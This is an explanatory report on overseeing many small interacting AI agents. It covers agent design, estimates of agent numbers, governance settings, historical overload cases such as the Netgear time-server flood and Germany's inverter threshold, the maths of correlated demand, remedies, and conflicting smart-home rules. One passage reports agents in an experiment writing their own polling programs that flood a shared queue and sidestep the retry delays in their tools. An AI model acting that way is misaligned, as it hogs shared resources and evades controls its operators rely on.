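# Oversight of environments with many small interacting AI agents

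## Small AI agents and the computing history behind the concern

A small AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a narrow task with few resources, often running on a phone, a home hub or a chip inside an appliance. One agent is easy enough to watch, but oversight becomes difficult when many share a home, a network or a market, because people then have to oversee all of them, and most belong to somebody else.

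A rented house in winter might have twelve AI agents at work in it. Each of the two parents has an assistant on a phone, and their teenager has built a third agent on a hobby circuit board. The heat pump's manufacturer runs one to keep the pump efficient, the electricity supplier runs one that cuts demand when electricity is expensive, and the landlord runs one to prevent damp. A car maker's agent charges the car, and a solar installer's agent manages the battery. The insurer's agent monitors for leaks and can shut off the water. An alarm company and a grocery service each have an agent that can open the front door, and the internet provider has one that allocates bandwidth. Five of the twelve agents can change the heating, and nobody in the house could list everything the twelve did the day before.

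The house is an invented example, somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, found from talks with industry that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But agents working for different people can already interact through the documents, calendars and code they share. The report counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them, which would include a thermostat as well as a calendar.

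### How an agent works

Each of the twelve is an agent because it runs in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the software plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. A language model does the planning. A harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also pause for a person's approval. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and other services.

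The landlord's agent might read a humidity of 71%, decide that the bedroom is too cold, raise the thermostat by a degree, read the sensor again half an hour later and then make no further change. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no loop, so it falls outside the definition. An old-fashioned thermostat has a loop but no language model, and it can do only the one thing its maker foresaw.

Many agents can also share one design. The heat pump maker writes a single agent and starts a copy for every house it serves. Each copy has its own readings and history and counts as a separate agent, but any flaw in the design is present in all of them.

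### Two kinds of small agent

Some small agents have their own language model. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on systems in which several language-model components cooperate across cloud servers, local computers and connected devices. The review covers 45 studies selected from 831 records. In 29 of them, researchers tested the systems on physical hardware, mostly with open models of fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). One system runs entirely on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A lightweight program recognises what a person is doing, and language models then write hourly and daily summaries. Another system, for industrial equipment, uses three separate small models for planning, execution and interaction, under a fixed controller.

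Privacy is a common reason for running the model on site, yet only two of the 45 studies measured privacy, and only six released code or data. This is little evidence for judging how such agents would behave in thousands of homes.

Other small agents are lightweight programs that call a large model running elsewhere. MimiClaw, for example, runs on the ESP32-S3, a microcontroller (a simple computer on a single chip) that costs about five dollars, or closer to ten on a board with the memory it needs. According to the manual in DFRobot's *MimiClaw*, a copy of the project's code, it draws half a watt and runs without Linux. The owner sends a message through the chat service Telegram, and the chip passes it over WiFi to a Claude or GPT model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The chip runs any requested tool and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until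 the task is done.

Of the agent's five tools, one searches the web, one fetches the time, and three add, list and remove scheduled jobs, so the model can schedule its own future work. Every 30 minutes by default, the chip also reads a list of tasks from a text file and prompts the model to deal with any unfinished item. No person has to be present. Other text files hold the agent's personality, facts about its owner and long-term notes, and all of them survive a restart.

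A five-dollar device can use a frontier model, and its owner can change that model with one typed command. Inspecting the hardware therefore won't reveal how capable the device is. Two identical boards may differ enormously in what they can work out, and the same board may be far more capable than it was the day before.

MimiClaw is also the most limited of its family. CNX Software, an embedded computing site, compared it with five related projects, including OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that inspired MimiClaw. MimiClaw is the only one of the six that cannot start helper agents. PycoClaw, another of the six, matches MimiClaw in price and power draw but can also drive a touchscreen and communicate over CAN, a wiring standard common in cars. Seeed's *ESPClaw* fits twenty tools on a two-dollar microcontroller.

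The two kinds are already becoming harder to tell apart. With ESP-Claw, a framework from Espressif, the company that makes the ESP32 chips, the owner describes a behaviour in a chat and a language model interprets the request. Once the owner confirms the behaviour, the device can save it as a local script that runs the same way every time, according to Elektor. The device then follows its scripts and calls a model only when no rule fits the event, according to ESP-Claw's own site. Other agents can also call the device through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. Espressif also sells a platform, announced by Espressif (2025), on which manufacturers run agents for their products in their own cloud accounts, so a lamp's agent may run in the cloud rather than in the lamp.

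"Low capability" can therefore mean a weak model, narrow permissions, little memory or a narrow task. The Raspberry Pi system has a weak model. MimiClaw can have a strong one, but its permissions are narrow, and its eight megabytes of working memory limit how much of a conversation it can send to the model. Its task is open-ended, since the manual invites owners to ask for anything. The insurer's agent in the imaginary house may have a strong model and ample memory, but its only task is to watch for leaks.

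Of the four limits (model, permissions, memory and task), permissions most firmly limit the direct harm one agent can do, because an agent can do little with a plan if it lacks the tools to carry it out. They are much less effective at limiting the harm a group can do. One agent may have access to the family's calendar and another to the front-door lock, so together they could let a stranger in when the house is empty. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to consider what their agents can do collectively when limiting their tools.

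### From ubiquitous computing to connected products

The idea of filling a building with small computers is decades old. Mark Weiser, chief technologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, coined the term "ubiquitous computing" around 1988 and set out the idea in a 1991 essay, *The Computer for the 21st Century*. He wanted to move computing from the desktop into ordinary objects, where people could use it without giving it much attention. He proposed devices in three sizes: tabs of about a centimetre, pads of about ten centimetres, and boards of about a metre. The laboratory built early versions, including a handheld called the PARCTab and a large interactive display called the LiveBoard.

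At the same laboratory, the artist Natalie Jeremijenko attached a length of string to a small motor wired to the office network. Network traffic made the string twitch, so anyone in the room could tell out of the corner of their eye how busy the network was. Weiser called this calm technology. As an oversight tool, the string let people monitor a whole population of machines with almost no effort, but it did not show which machine was causing the traffic.

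Industry went on to build part of Weiser's programme, along with some simpler technology. Mobile phones spread almost everywhere, as did billions of embedded devices, which are computers built into other products such as routers, lamps and thermostats. Most of these devices repeat a fixed set of functions. The electronic price label on a supermarket shelf may be the closest equivalent to Weiser's tab. Researchers in the field had expected computers to take over routine work while people supervised and set policy. But technology that people don't notice is hard to supervise, and language-model agents make this problem more serious by adding planning to devices that people have already learned to ignore.

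### How many devices, and how many agents

The count of devices is fairly reliable. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* estimates that the "internet of things", the industry's name for connected objects, had 22.3 billion connections in 2025, of which 17.5 billion used short-range radio. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) counts 21 billion active devices at the end of that year, almost 60% of them consumer products, and IoT Analytics estimates 21.1 billion. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, gives a much lower figure of just over 4 billion. This is close to Ericsson's 4.9 billion for wide-area connections alone, so it probably excludes the short-range devices common in homes.

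Forecasts diverge more. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion connections in 2031, while Transforma Insights does not expect 48 billion devices until 2035.

Agents are much harder to count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, found them difficult to track because the field changes quickly and developers document it inconsistently. Market research firm IDC still publishes totals. In December 2025 its *Agent Adoption* (2025) forecast more than 1 billion active agents by 2029, forty times the 2025 number, which implies about 25 million in 2025. By July 2026 IDC had higher figures, which TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* reports as 28.6 million for 2025, 79.4 million for 2026 and 2.2 billion for 2030.

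If the 2026 figure is right, there is about one active agent for every 270 connected devices. The figure uses a measure from the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, "daily active agents", which counts agents that do useful work in business processes on a given day, so it would probably exclude the teenager's hobby board.

Other reports give very different totals, most likely because they count different things. In *Forecast Analysis*, the Gartner analysts Arnott, Scheibenreif and Middleton (2025) expected there to be 1.8 billion household "machine customers" in 2026. Gartner uses this term for connected products that can buy things for their owners. That figure is more than twenty times IDC's total for agents of every kind. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives China only 4.95 million active agents in 2026, about 6% of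 IDC's world total, although Transforma Insights finds that 35% of the world's connected devices are there.

A more reliable approach is to estimate how many agents the world's hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026) did this for the research institute Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve at once. With the most capable models, the result equals the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. An agent running nonstop works about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time worker, so that equals roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about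 1.9 billion.

These are ceilings on capacity, and they assume agents that run continuously, but small agents are idle most of the time. A board that wakes every half hour and uses a model for one minute takes up a thirtieth of a continuous session, so the capacity for one nonstop agent could serve about thirty such boards if their owners' schedules were evenly spread out. If all thirty woke at the same minute, they would need thirty times that capacity.

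IDC forecasts that agents will take 217 billion actions a day by 2029, or about one action per agent every seven minutes. No staff of human reviewers could approve each of those actions.

### Who is in a position to oversee them

Oversight, as Reid and colleagues use the word, requires that the people responsible can observe what agents are doing, understand it, and intervene. People can easily have one of these abilities without the others. In the imaginary house, the router's log might show that the landlord's agent sent forty messages last night, but not why. The parents could unplug their teenager's board but not the electricity supplier's agent, which runs on a server in another city, even if they understood exactly what it was doing wrong.

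Oversight gets harder as the number of agents grows. Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. In most of those pairs, the agents will never affect each other, but someone has to know in which pairs they do.

The Gradient Institute report sorts deployments into three settings according to who governs the agents, since who can observe and who can act depends on this. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The heat pump maker's fleet fits this setting as long as its agents deal only with one another, so the company can read every log and switch off any copy.

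Federated governance covers agents from several organisations that have accepted common rules, as in an online marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents but cannot see much of what the others are doing. In the report's example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller had been another department, a manager could have cancelled the order. Because the seller is another firm, the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

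In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. An agent's owner may not know whom the other party works for, or even whether it is an agent. The report recommends treating any stranger as potentially hostile.

The setting depends on the minimum governance that two interacting agents share, so a single house can contain all three settings. If the landlord, the electricity supplier and the heat pump maker joined a shared energy platform, their agents would be in a federation. If the teenager's board contacted the grocery service's agent, that exchange would be in the open setting.

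The framework is also least complete for homes. It assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in an interaction and does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the teenager's board and a parent's phone. Households also lack the compliance departments that let companies refuse a risky agent, so the decision falls to whoever set up the WiFi.

Simple devices have already caused problems through their numbers, without any language model. In 2003 Netgear home routers, each following its program, flooded a university's time server with requests, and in 2016 the Mirai malware took over many cameras and routers. Reid and colleagues argue that failures among interacting agents often cannot be traced to any one of them. If so, inspecting individual agents is an incomplete safeguard, however well people do it. This leaves the question of which failures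 arise from the number of agents and the ways they interact, even when every agent works as its owner intended.

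## Identical agents overloading a shared service

The simplest failure of this kind needs only many copies of one program and a service they all use. The Netgear routers of 2003 are a well-documented case because the engineers whose service was overloaded published their measurements.

### The Netgear flood of 2003

The University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a public time server, which other computers could contact to set their clocks. On the morning of 14 May 2003, traffic into the campus network began to climb well above its usual peak of about 40,000 packets a second. (A packet is a small unit of network data, and a request for the time fits into one.) Within two hours the surge was causing trouble for some older campus routers. Staff soon traced it to requests for the time server, all with the same unusual port number, 23457 (University of Wisconsin, 2003). They took it for an attack by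 somebody forging thousands of addresses, blocked the packets at their internet provider's border, and expected the flood to die down within hours.

A month later the traffic had grown to more than 250,000 packets a second, and the provider's routers were discarding all of it. Staff let a small amount through and found well-formed requests from real addresses, many of them sending one every second. Colleagues at two other universities looked up addresses on their own networks and both times found a Netgear home router. The Wisconsin engineers then downloaded Netgear's firmware, the software inside the routers, and searched it for readable text. It contained the port number and the numerical address of their own server.

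A short program in the router sent a request to that one fixed address. If no answer came within a second, it sent another request every second until one arrived. It then waited between a minute and 24 hours before sending a new request, depending on the model and firmware version. Owners had no easy way to change this, and few seemed to know that the router kept time at all.

Netgear told the university that it had made 707,147 of the affected devices. For its worst case the university rounded this to 700,000, each sending one 76-byte packet a second:

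700,000 packets × 76 bytes × 8 bits = 425,600,000 bits, or about 426 megabits, per second

A single router sends 608 bits a second, so an engineer testing one on a bench would have had little reason to worry.

The block took the load off the server, but it also cut off the answers, and routers slowed down only when they got an answer. With answers, the 700,000 routers would have sent about 11,700 requests a second if each asked once a minute, or about eight a second if each asked once a day. Without answers, each could ask once a second, for a total of 700,000 requests a second. Blocking is the usual response to an attack because attackers tend to give up, but the blocked routers kept asking at their fastest rate.

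Congestion alone had the same effect. In *The Rising Tide*, a study of accidental floods like this one, Clayton points out that once the path to the server became crowded, the routers that got an answer would send their next request before the others had received their first answer, so the flood could outlast whatever had started it. Some routers could never get an answer. According to Mills, Levine and colleagues, in *Coping with Overload on the Network Time Protocol Public Servers*, an owner could accidentally set the router's own firewall to reject the server's replies. The university saw hundreds of routers that kept flooding the server while it was answering them.

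Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, had a smaller version of the same problem. About 85,000 routers made by SMC Networks were checking its time servers a few times a day. The operators decided this was too much and blocked the routers, whose firmware responded by checking twice a minute.

Wisconsin resumed answering the routers' time requests. Its engineers and Netgear's agreed that they could not rely on owners to install new firmware, and expected many of the routers to stay in use for years. They considered putting time servers at three sites around the state to share the load. They also considered withdrawing a block of as many as 4,096 of the university's internet addresses, so that networks elsewhere would discard the requests before they reached Wisconsin. They rejected a suggestion to send back the wrong time to get the owners' attention, partly because few owners would notice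 and partly because a public time server should give the right time.

### How independent timers fall into step

The Netgear routers sent so much because they were all waiting for the same thing. Devices that merely act on a timer can also synchronize, even if they start at different moments, as Floyd and Jacobson (1994) showed in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*. Each router on their laboratory's network sent the others an update every 120 seconds. In 1988 they noticed that within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending their updates at the same time.

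The cause was the way each router reset its timer. When the timer ran out, the router spent a fraction of a second preparing and sending its update, and it also processed any update that arrived from another router in the meantime. It reset its timer only after finishing this work. Suppose router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy. A then has to process B's update and B has to process A's, so they finish together and begin the next 120 seconds together. Because each now has an extra update to process, the pair takes slightly longer over each round than a lone router does. The pair drifts later relative to the rest until it overlaps with a third router, which joins it. A larger group drifts faster and picks up the others more quickly.

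The change is also abrupt. Below a certain number of routers, the updates stay spread out, and even if a power failure synchronises them, they drift apart again. Above that number, they almost always end up synchronised. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, adding a single router can be enough to synchronise the whole network. A trial with ten devices could therefore run smoothly even if eleven would synchronise.

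Devices can also synchronize in more ordinary ways. Mills and colleagues found that requests to the US Naval Observatory's time servers peaked at 7,000 packets a second on the hour and dropped to 5,000 in between, apparently because many people had scheduled their scripts hourly. A server that recovers from a failure can also synchronize the clients that were waiting for it. If a power cut restarts every MimiClaw board in a town at once, and each then starts its half-hour timer, they may all call the model provider together 30 minutes later.

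Whether language models synchronise by reading about one another is harder to predict. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself, then chose to move forward, move back or stay, without being told to line up. The researchers tried two step sizes in which a move carried the agent in its chosen direction. With a small GPT model, the agents lined up at both sizes in every run when the description was a short set of summary statistics, and in no run when it was a histogram (a table of how many agents were in each part of the circle). With a Claude model and the larger step, they lined up in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary. The agents had no task beyond moving around a circle,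 so the experiment only loosely resembles a real service. Still, it means that knowing which model a fleet uses is not enough to predict whether the fleet will synchronise, and that changing the format of a status message could start or stop the problem.

### One threshold in hundreds of thousands of inverters

Devices can act together without exchanging messages if they all monitor the same signal. Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers are using. Döring, of the energy consultancy Ecofys, traces what German engineers called the 50.2 hertz problem to a rule from 2005 and 2006 that required small generators to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Solar panels were disconnected by their inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid. There was so little solar power at the time that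 switching the panels off hardly mattered.

By the middle of 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a summary by the German economics ministry (BMWi), installations with a capacity of around 9 gigawatts could have switched off at the same instant on a sunny day. Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts. The European grid keeps enough in reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz, the level at which these installations would switch off, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006.

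Every inverter would have been following its instructions correctly. The rule made sense for each of them, since some generators do need to stop when a grid has too much power, but it could not control how many stopped. The ministry later found the same flaw at low frequencies. Wind farms and other small plants totalling 27 gigawatts would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, just when the grid was short of power.

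Household agents will have many signals like this to monitor. If an electricity supplier's agent starts charging the battery in every home when the price falls below ten cents, the price is a shared trigger, as the frequency was in Germany.

### What correlation does to total demand

Suppose a service has n agents as customers, and each makes a request with probability p in any given second. The average demand is then n × p requests per second. How far demand varies from that average depends on how similarly the agents behave, measured by r, the correlation between any two agents' requests. At r = 0, knowing that one agent made a request doesn't help predict whether another will, while at r = 1, either all the agents make a request in a given second or none do.

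Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the derivation. A single agent's request has a variance (a measure of spread) of p(1 − p), so n independent agents have a total variance of n p(1 − p). Correlation adds a term for every ordered pair of agents. There are n(n − 1) of these, and each contributes r p(1 − p). Adding the two parts and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average:

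standard deviation = √( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1) r) )

If 100,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a request in a given second, they make an average of 100 requests a second. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is √99.9, or about 10, and an operator who builds for 150 requests a second will almost never run short. If r is instead 0.01, a correlation that someone watching two of the agents probably wouldn't notice, the last factor in the formula rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to about 316.

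Because demand can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 316 around an average of 100 means that demand comes in bursts. For example, there could be no requests in ten seconds out of every eleven and 1,100 in the other. Or there could be about 99 requests every second, except that about once every 28 hours all 100,000 agents call at once. Both patterns have the same average and very nearly the same standard deviation, so an operator can use the formula to see that the service is too small, but not to work out how large to make it. For that they would need to know what makes the agents act together and how many of them respond to it.

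Adding more customers doesn't smooth out the load either. Swings in load shrink relative to the average as a population of independent agents grows, which is why a large telephone exchange needs fewer lines per customer than a small one. This improvement soon stops when the agents are correlated. In the example, the standard deviation would stay at about three times the average however many agents joined.

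### How alike language-model agents are

Nobody has measured r for a large population of agents in people's homes. The laboratory evidence suggests r can be far above 0.01 when agents share a model and a situation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives examples of agents making the same choices. In one experiment, researchers asked 30 agents to build a game together. The agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Each could create its own branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) and give it any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

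In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that checked the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. That is thirty times the retry rate Netgear's programmers had chosen, and the agents arrived at it by themselves. Each agent had a reason to check so often, because the one that asks most often has the best chance of getting a place when one opens. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. These figures come from a single run, and Anthropic does not give the number of jobs the system could have handled, so they show a great deal of wasted traffic but not how much work was lost.

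Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. Expecting more variation is reasonable for personal assistants that have spent a year with different owners. It is less reasonable for a manufacturer's fleet, in which a hundred thousand heat pumps may run the same model with the same instructions on the same cold morning.

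*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Groups of four agents had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in something, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of random digits unrelated to the task. When each agent had its own identifier, the choices were about as spread out as independent draws. When all four had the same one, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, against roughly 20% expected by chance. The models seemed to treat the identifier as a number and take part if it was low enough.

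Each agent still took part about a third of the time, so no single agent's record would have looked wrong. But the group's penalty, which grows with the distance from the target, rose to between 3.5 and 3.8 times its value for independent agents. For four agents, the last factor in the formula is 1 + 3r, so these ratios imply a correlation somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9.

Showing agents the demand for a service can also lead them to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B could take two. In one version, agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A, the ten it turned away all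 switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the totals were hidden, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

Hiding the totals isn't a safe general rule, though. In a second version, server A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report was out of date, so agents learned from the totals that A was working again. Under one set of instructions, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines with the totals and 74% without them.

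Mori and Johnson compared language models with coin flips in a game where a few agents repeatedly choose whether to use a service of fixed capacity. If four agents share two places and each flips a fair coin, they overload the service 31% of the time. The smaller commercial models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and the larger ones in 73%. This is weak evidence that more capable models do worse, because the runs differed in more than model size, and several of the models are now old. Instructions also had a large effect. Three agents overloaded a one-place service 25% of the time when told to be cautious and 89% of the time when told to be optimistic.

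### Remedies and what they cost

The standard remedy for a flood of retries is exponential backoff. A client that gets no answer waits one second before trying again, then two, then four, up to a set maximum. The widely used public software for time servers has long done something similar, starting at one request every 64 seconds and slowing to one every 1,024. With the same 1,024-second maximum, 700,000 unanswered Netgear routers would eventually have sent a total of about 680 requests a second.

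Backoff also needs a random delay. Otherwise, clients that fail together will retry together, after one second, three seconds, seven and so on, and the server will get the same burst of requests at longer intervals. The random delay has to be fairly large. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers which took 0.3 seconds to process an update would need at least a second of randomness to stay out of step. A simple and generous choice is to draw each interval at random between half and one and a half times the average.

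A client that has backed off to 1,024 seconds between attempts may take 17 minutes to discover that the service is back. That delay hardly matters for a router's clock, but it could matter a lot for an agent that has to ask a remote model whether to shut off the water. Backoff also can't fix a service that is too small for its normal load.

Telling language-model agents to be random works poorly. In the experiment with the identifiers, Ezaki and colleagues told the agents to choose at random and independently of one another, but 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups that shared an identifier were still unanimous. When software instead gave each agent its own random number, all 768 answers followed the rule of taking part exactly when the number was below a third. In the two-server experiment, giving each agent a private number with no explanation raised the jobs completed in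 the final round from 6.0 to about 7.3 out of a possible 8 for Sol, but barely changed what Haiku and Luna did.

Imposing the delay in ordinary code is therefore safer than relying on the model to use a number well. The code also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. Anthropic's agents wrote their own polling programs, which a retry delay in their usual web tool would not have slowed.

Staggered thresholds keep identical agents from all responding to a shared signal at once, as random delays do for timers. Germany's older solar installations of more than ten kilowatts now switch off at a range of frequencies, and newer ones reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, according to pv Europe. Giving each unit a different setting in the factory would have cost next to nothing. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the body that sets technical rules for German grids,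 counted about 315,000 installations to alter, most of which would need a visit from a technician. It estimated that the work would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per installation, and take about three years. The work then ran late because it involved owners, installers, network operators and inverter makers, pv magazine (2014) reported. Staggering also has a smaller but permanent drawback, which is that the units with the most sensitive settings switch off first, and somebody has to decide which owners get those settings.

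A quota limits how much any one client can request. The time servers that Mills and colleagues describe dropped a request if it came less than two seconds after the client's previous one, or if the client's average gap between requests was under five seconds. In a sample from the US standards institute, NIST, 14% of clients accounted for 78% of the load, so limiting the heaviest users could reduce the load substantially. But the servers identified clients by internet address, which many machines can share. A single university firewall had 2,000 clients behind it. A dozen agents in one house would likewise look like one very busy client. Dropping requests can also make a badly designed client send more of them, as happened in Wisconsin. The servers could send a reply known as a "kiss-o'-death", which signals the client to slow down or stop, but this works only if the client's software is written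 to recognise it.

Quotas per client also don't solve the problem in the formula. If 100,000 agents each make one request in the same second, all of them are within any sensible limit. The operator then needs to cap the total number of requests and divide that allowance among the agents. Telephone companies have done this during disasters and the rush for popular concerts by withholding the dial tone from different groups of customers in turn. This is fair over time, but customers can't call an ambulance while their group has no dial tone.

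The last remedy, running a variety of models, is the most appealing but has the weakest evidence. It is expensive because a manufacturer must test, license and update several models instead of one. It also may not make the agents much more independent. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and to Google's Gemini models, the answers agreed in 91% to 95% of cases for most of the targets they tried, against 53% expected by chance. They did not test groups that mixed the models, so nobody knows yet how such a group would behave.

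Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a mixed population of seven agents built on six very small models of the kind that could run on a phone or in a car. When the shared resource had room for more than about half of the agents, varied models that learned from experience almost eliminated overload. When it had room for fewer, these models overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should give all the cars identical cheap firmware.

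That advice needs some care, because the "identical" population in the comparison was a calculation in which every device flips its own coin, with the odds set to match the capacity. Real copies of one model reading the same data would not act independently, and when Johnson's identical devices were also allowed to learn, they did worst under scarcity. The result supports independent randomness set to the right rate. This is easy to implement, but somebody has to know how many agents there are and how much load the service can take.

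Most of these remedies depend on the company that makes the client, but the overload affects whoever runs the service. Netgear cooperated with the University of Wisconsin, produced new firmware and later donated $375,000 to the university. Plonka's *Embedding Globally-Routable Internet Addresses Considered Harmful* made one lesson an official recommendation for internet engineers. Yet in 2005 the operator of a Danish time server found that D-Link routers were sending the server about three million unwanted requests a day. Clayton observes that the routers' owners had little reason to care, because most people are barely affected if their router has the wrong time.

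Germany got its inverters changed by passing a law. Network operators had to organise the work, electricity customers paid for it through their bills, and owners who refused to cooperate could lose the payments for their solar power. Netgear had no similar way to make its customers act, and it didn't know who most of them were because very few had registered their routers.

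## Harmless rules that conflict in a shared space

The Netgear routers and the German inverters caused trouble because huge numbers of them did the same thing. Two automations that do different things can also cause trouble, even in a single house where both work as their owner intended.

Suppose a ground-floor bedroom has an electric heater and a motorised window. One rule turns the heater on when the room falls below 18°C and off when it reaches 23°C. In July, the owner added a second rule that opens the window at 24°C to cool the room on hot days. The heater stops one degree before the window opens, so the two rules look safe together.

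On a January morning the bedroom heater comes on. *TAPFixer* (2024), a study of faults in home automation, reports that a heater takes 10 to 15 minutes to warm a room by one degree, so the room reaches 23°C after 50 to 75 minutes and the heater switches off. The heater is still hot, so the room keeps warming. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) found that a room could climb from 82°F to 85°F after its heater had switched off, and stay there for about half an hour. The same rise of about 1.7°C would take this bedroom to 24.7°C, and the window opens before it gets that warm. If the family has left by then, the house is unlocked. Cold air brings the room back below 18°C, and the heater starts again with the window still open.

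The owner might add a third rule that keeps the window shut when nobody is home. Ding and colleagues describe how that rule can fail too. In their example, the house counts as occupied whenever a motion sensor detects movement. A robot vacuum that starts cleaning at noon sets off the sensor, so the window can open in an empty house. In a similar example from *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021), the vacuum's movement also unlocks the patio door and turns on the heater.

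### What the rules share

The heater rule and the window rule affect each other through the air in the room. Rules can also affect each other through a device that both control or data that both use. Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications*, looked for all three kinds of interaction among 267 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. The apps form 35,511 pairs. In 2,844 of them, the two apps could affect each other, and at least two of the researchers read the code of each such pair and judged whether one app could defeat the purpose of the other.

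| What the two apps share | Pairs examined | Pairs in conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device | 1,438 | 829 (57.6%) | One app unlocks the door when it detects smoke; the other locks it when somebody leaves |
| A physical channel | 325 | 294 (90.5%) | A vacuum sets off the motion sensor of a burglar alarm |
| A stored setting (home, away or night) | 1,081 | 124 (11.5%) | A security app changes the setting during a break-in; a bedtime app changes it back |

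The figure for physical channels is an upper bound, because the researchers assumed that every lamp, speaker and vacuum was close enough to the other app's sensor to affect it. When Ding and colleagues ran the devices in a three-room home, only 39 of 130 potential physical interactions were real.

In 197 of the pairs that shared a device, one app relied on its own saved copy of the device's state. One such app turns on a fan when the air is humid and records that the fan is on. If somebody switches the fan off through a different app, the record doesn't change. When the humidity rises again, the first app does nothing because its record still shows the fan as on.

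### Why testing falls behind

A home with 30 automations has 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6 = 4,060 triples. Running continuously, one-hour tests would take 18 days for the pairs and another 24 weeks for the triples. They would still miss the conflict between the heater and the window, which takes more than an hour to appear, and a test in July might miss conflicts that occur only in January. A thirty-first automation would add 30 pairs and 435 triples.

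Testers may not need to check every group of three automations. Trimananda and colleagues inspected many such groups and found no kind of interaction that didn't already occur in pairs. A tester could therefore record which automations affect which others, then follow the links. The harm may still appear only at the end of a chain. A vacuum that sets off a motion sensor is a nuisance, and a door that unlocks when somebody comes home is a convenience, but if the door relies on that sensor, the vacuum could unlock it while nobody is home.

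To estimate how common such chains are, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, examined 19,323 rules that people had published on IFTTT, a service for linking devices and websites with "if this, then that" instructions. They labelled each trigger and action according to who could cause it and who could see it. A rule counted as potentially unsafe if an outsider could use it to control something private, or if it passed private information to a wider audience. They found that 49.9% of the rules were potentially unsafe, and 37.0% were unsafe however they resolved the doubtful labels. One potentially unsafe rule opened a window when the house got too hot, so a burglar who could cut the power to the air conditioning could get in.

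Most of these faults lie within a single rule. The researchers had no record of which rules each person used, so to study chains of rules they simulated users from the data, 500 for each of two sampling methods. Simulated users with 30 rules had an average of 1.2 chains under one method and 1.7 under the other, and nearly all the chains were two rules long. That is roughly one chain for every 250 to 360 pairs of rules, so someone testing pairs by hand would rarely find one.

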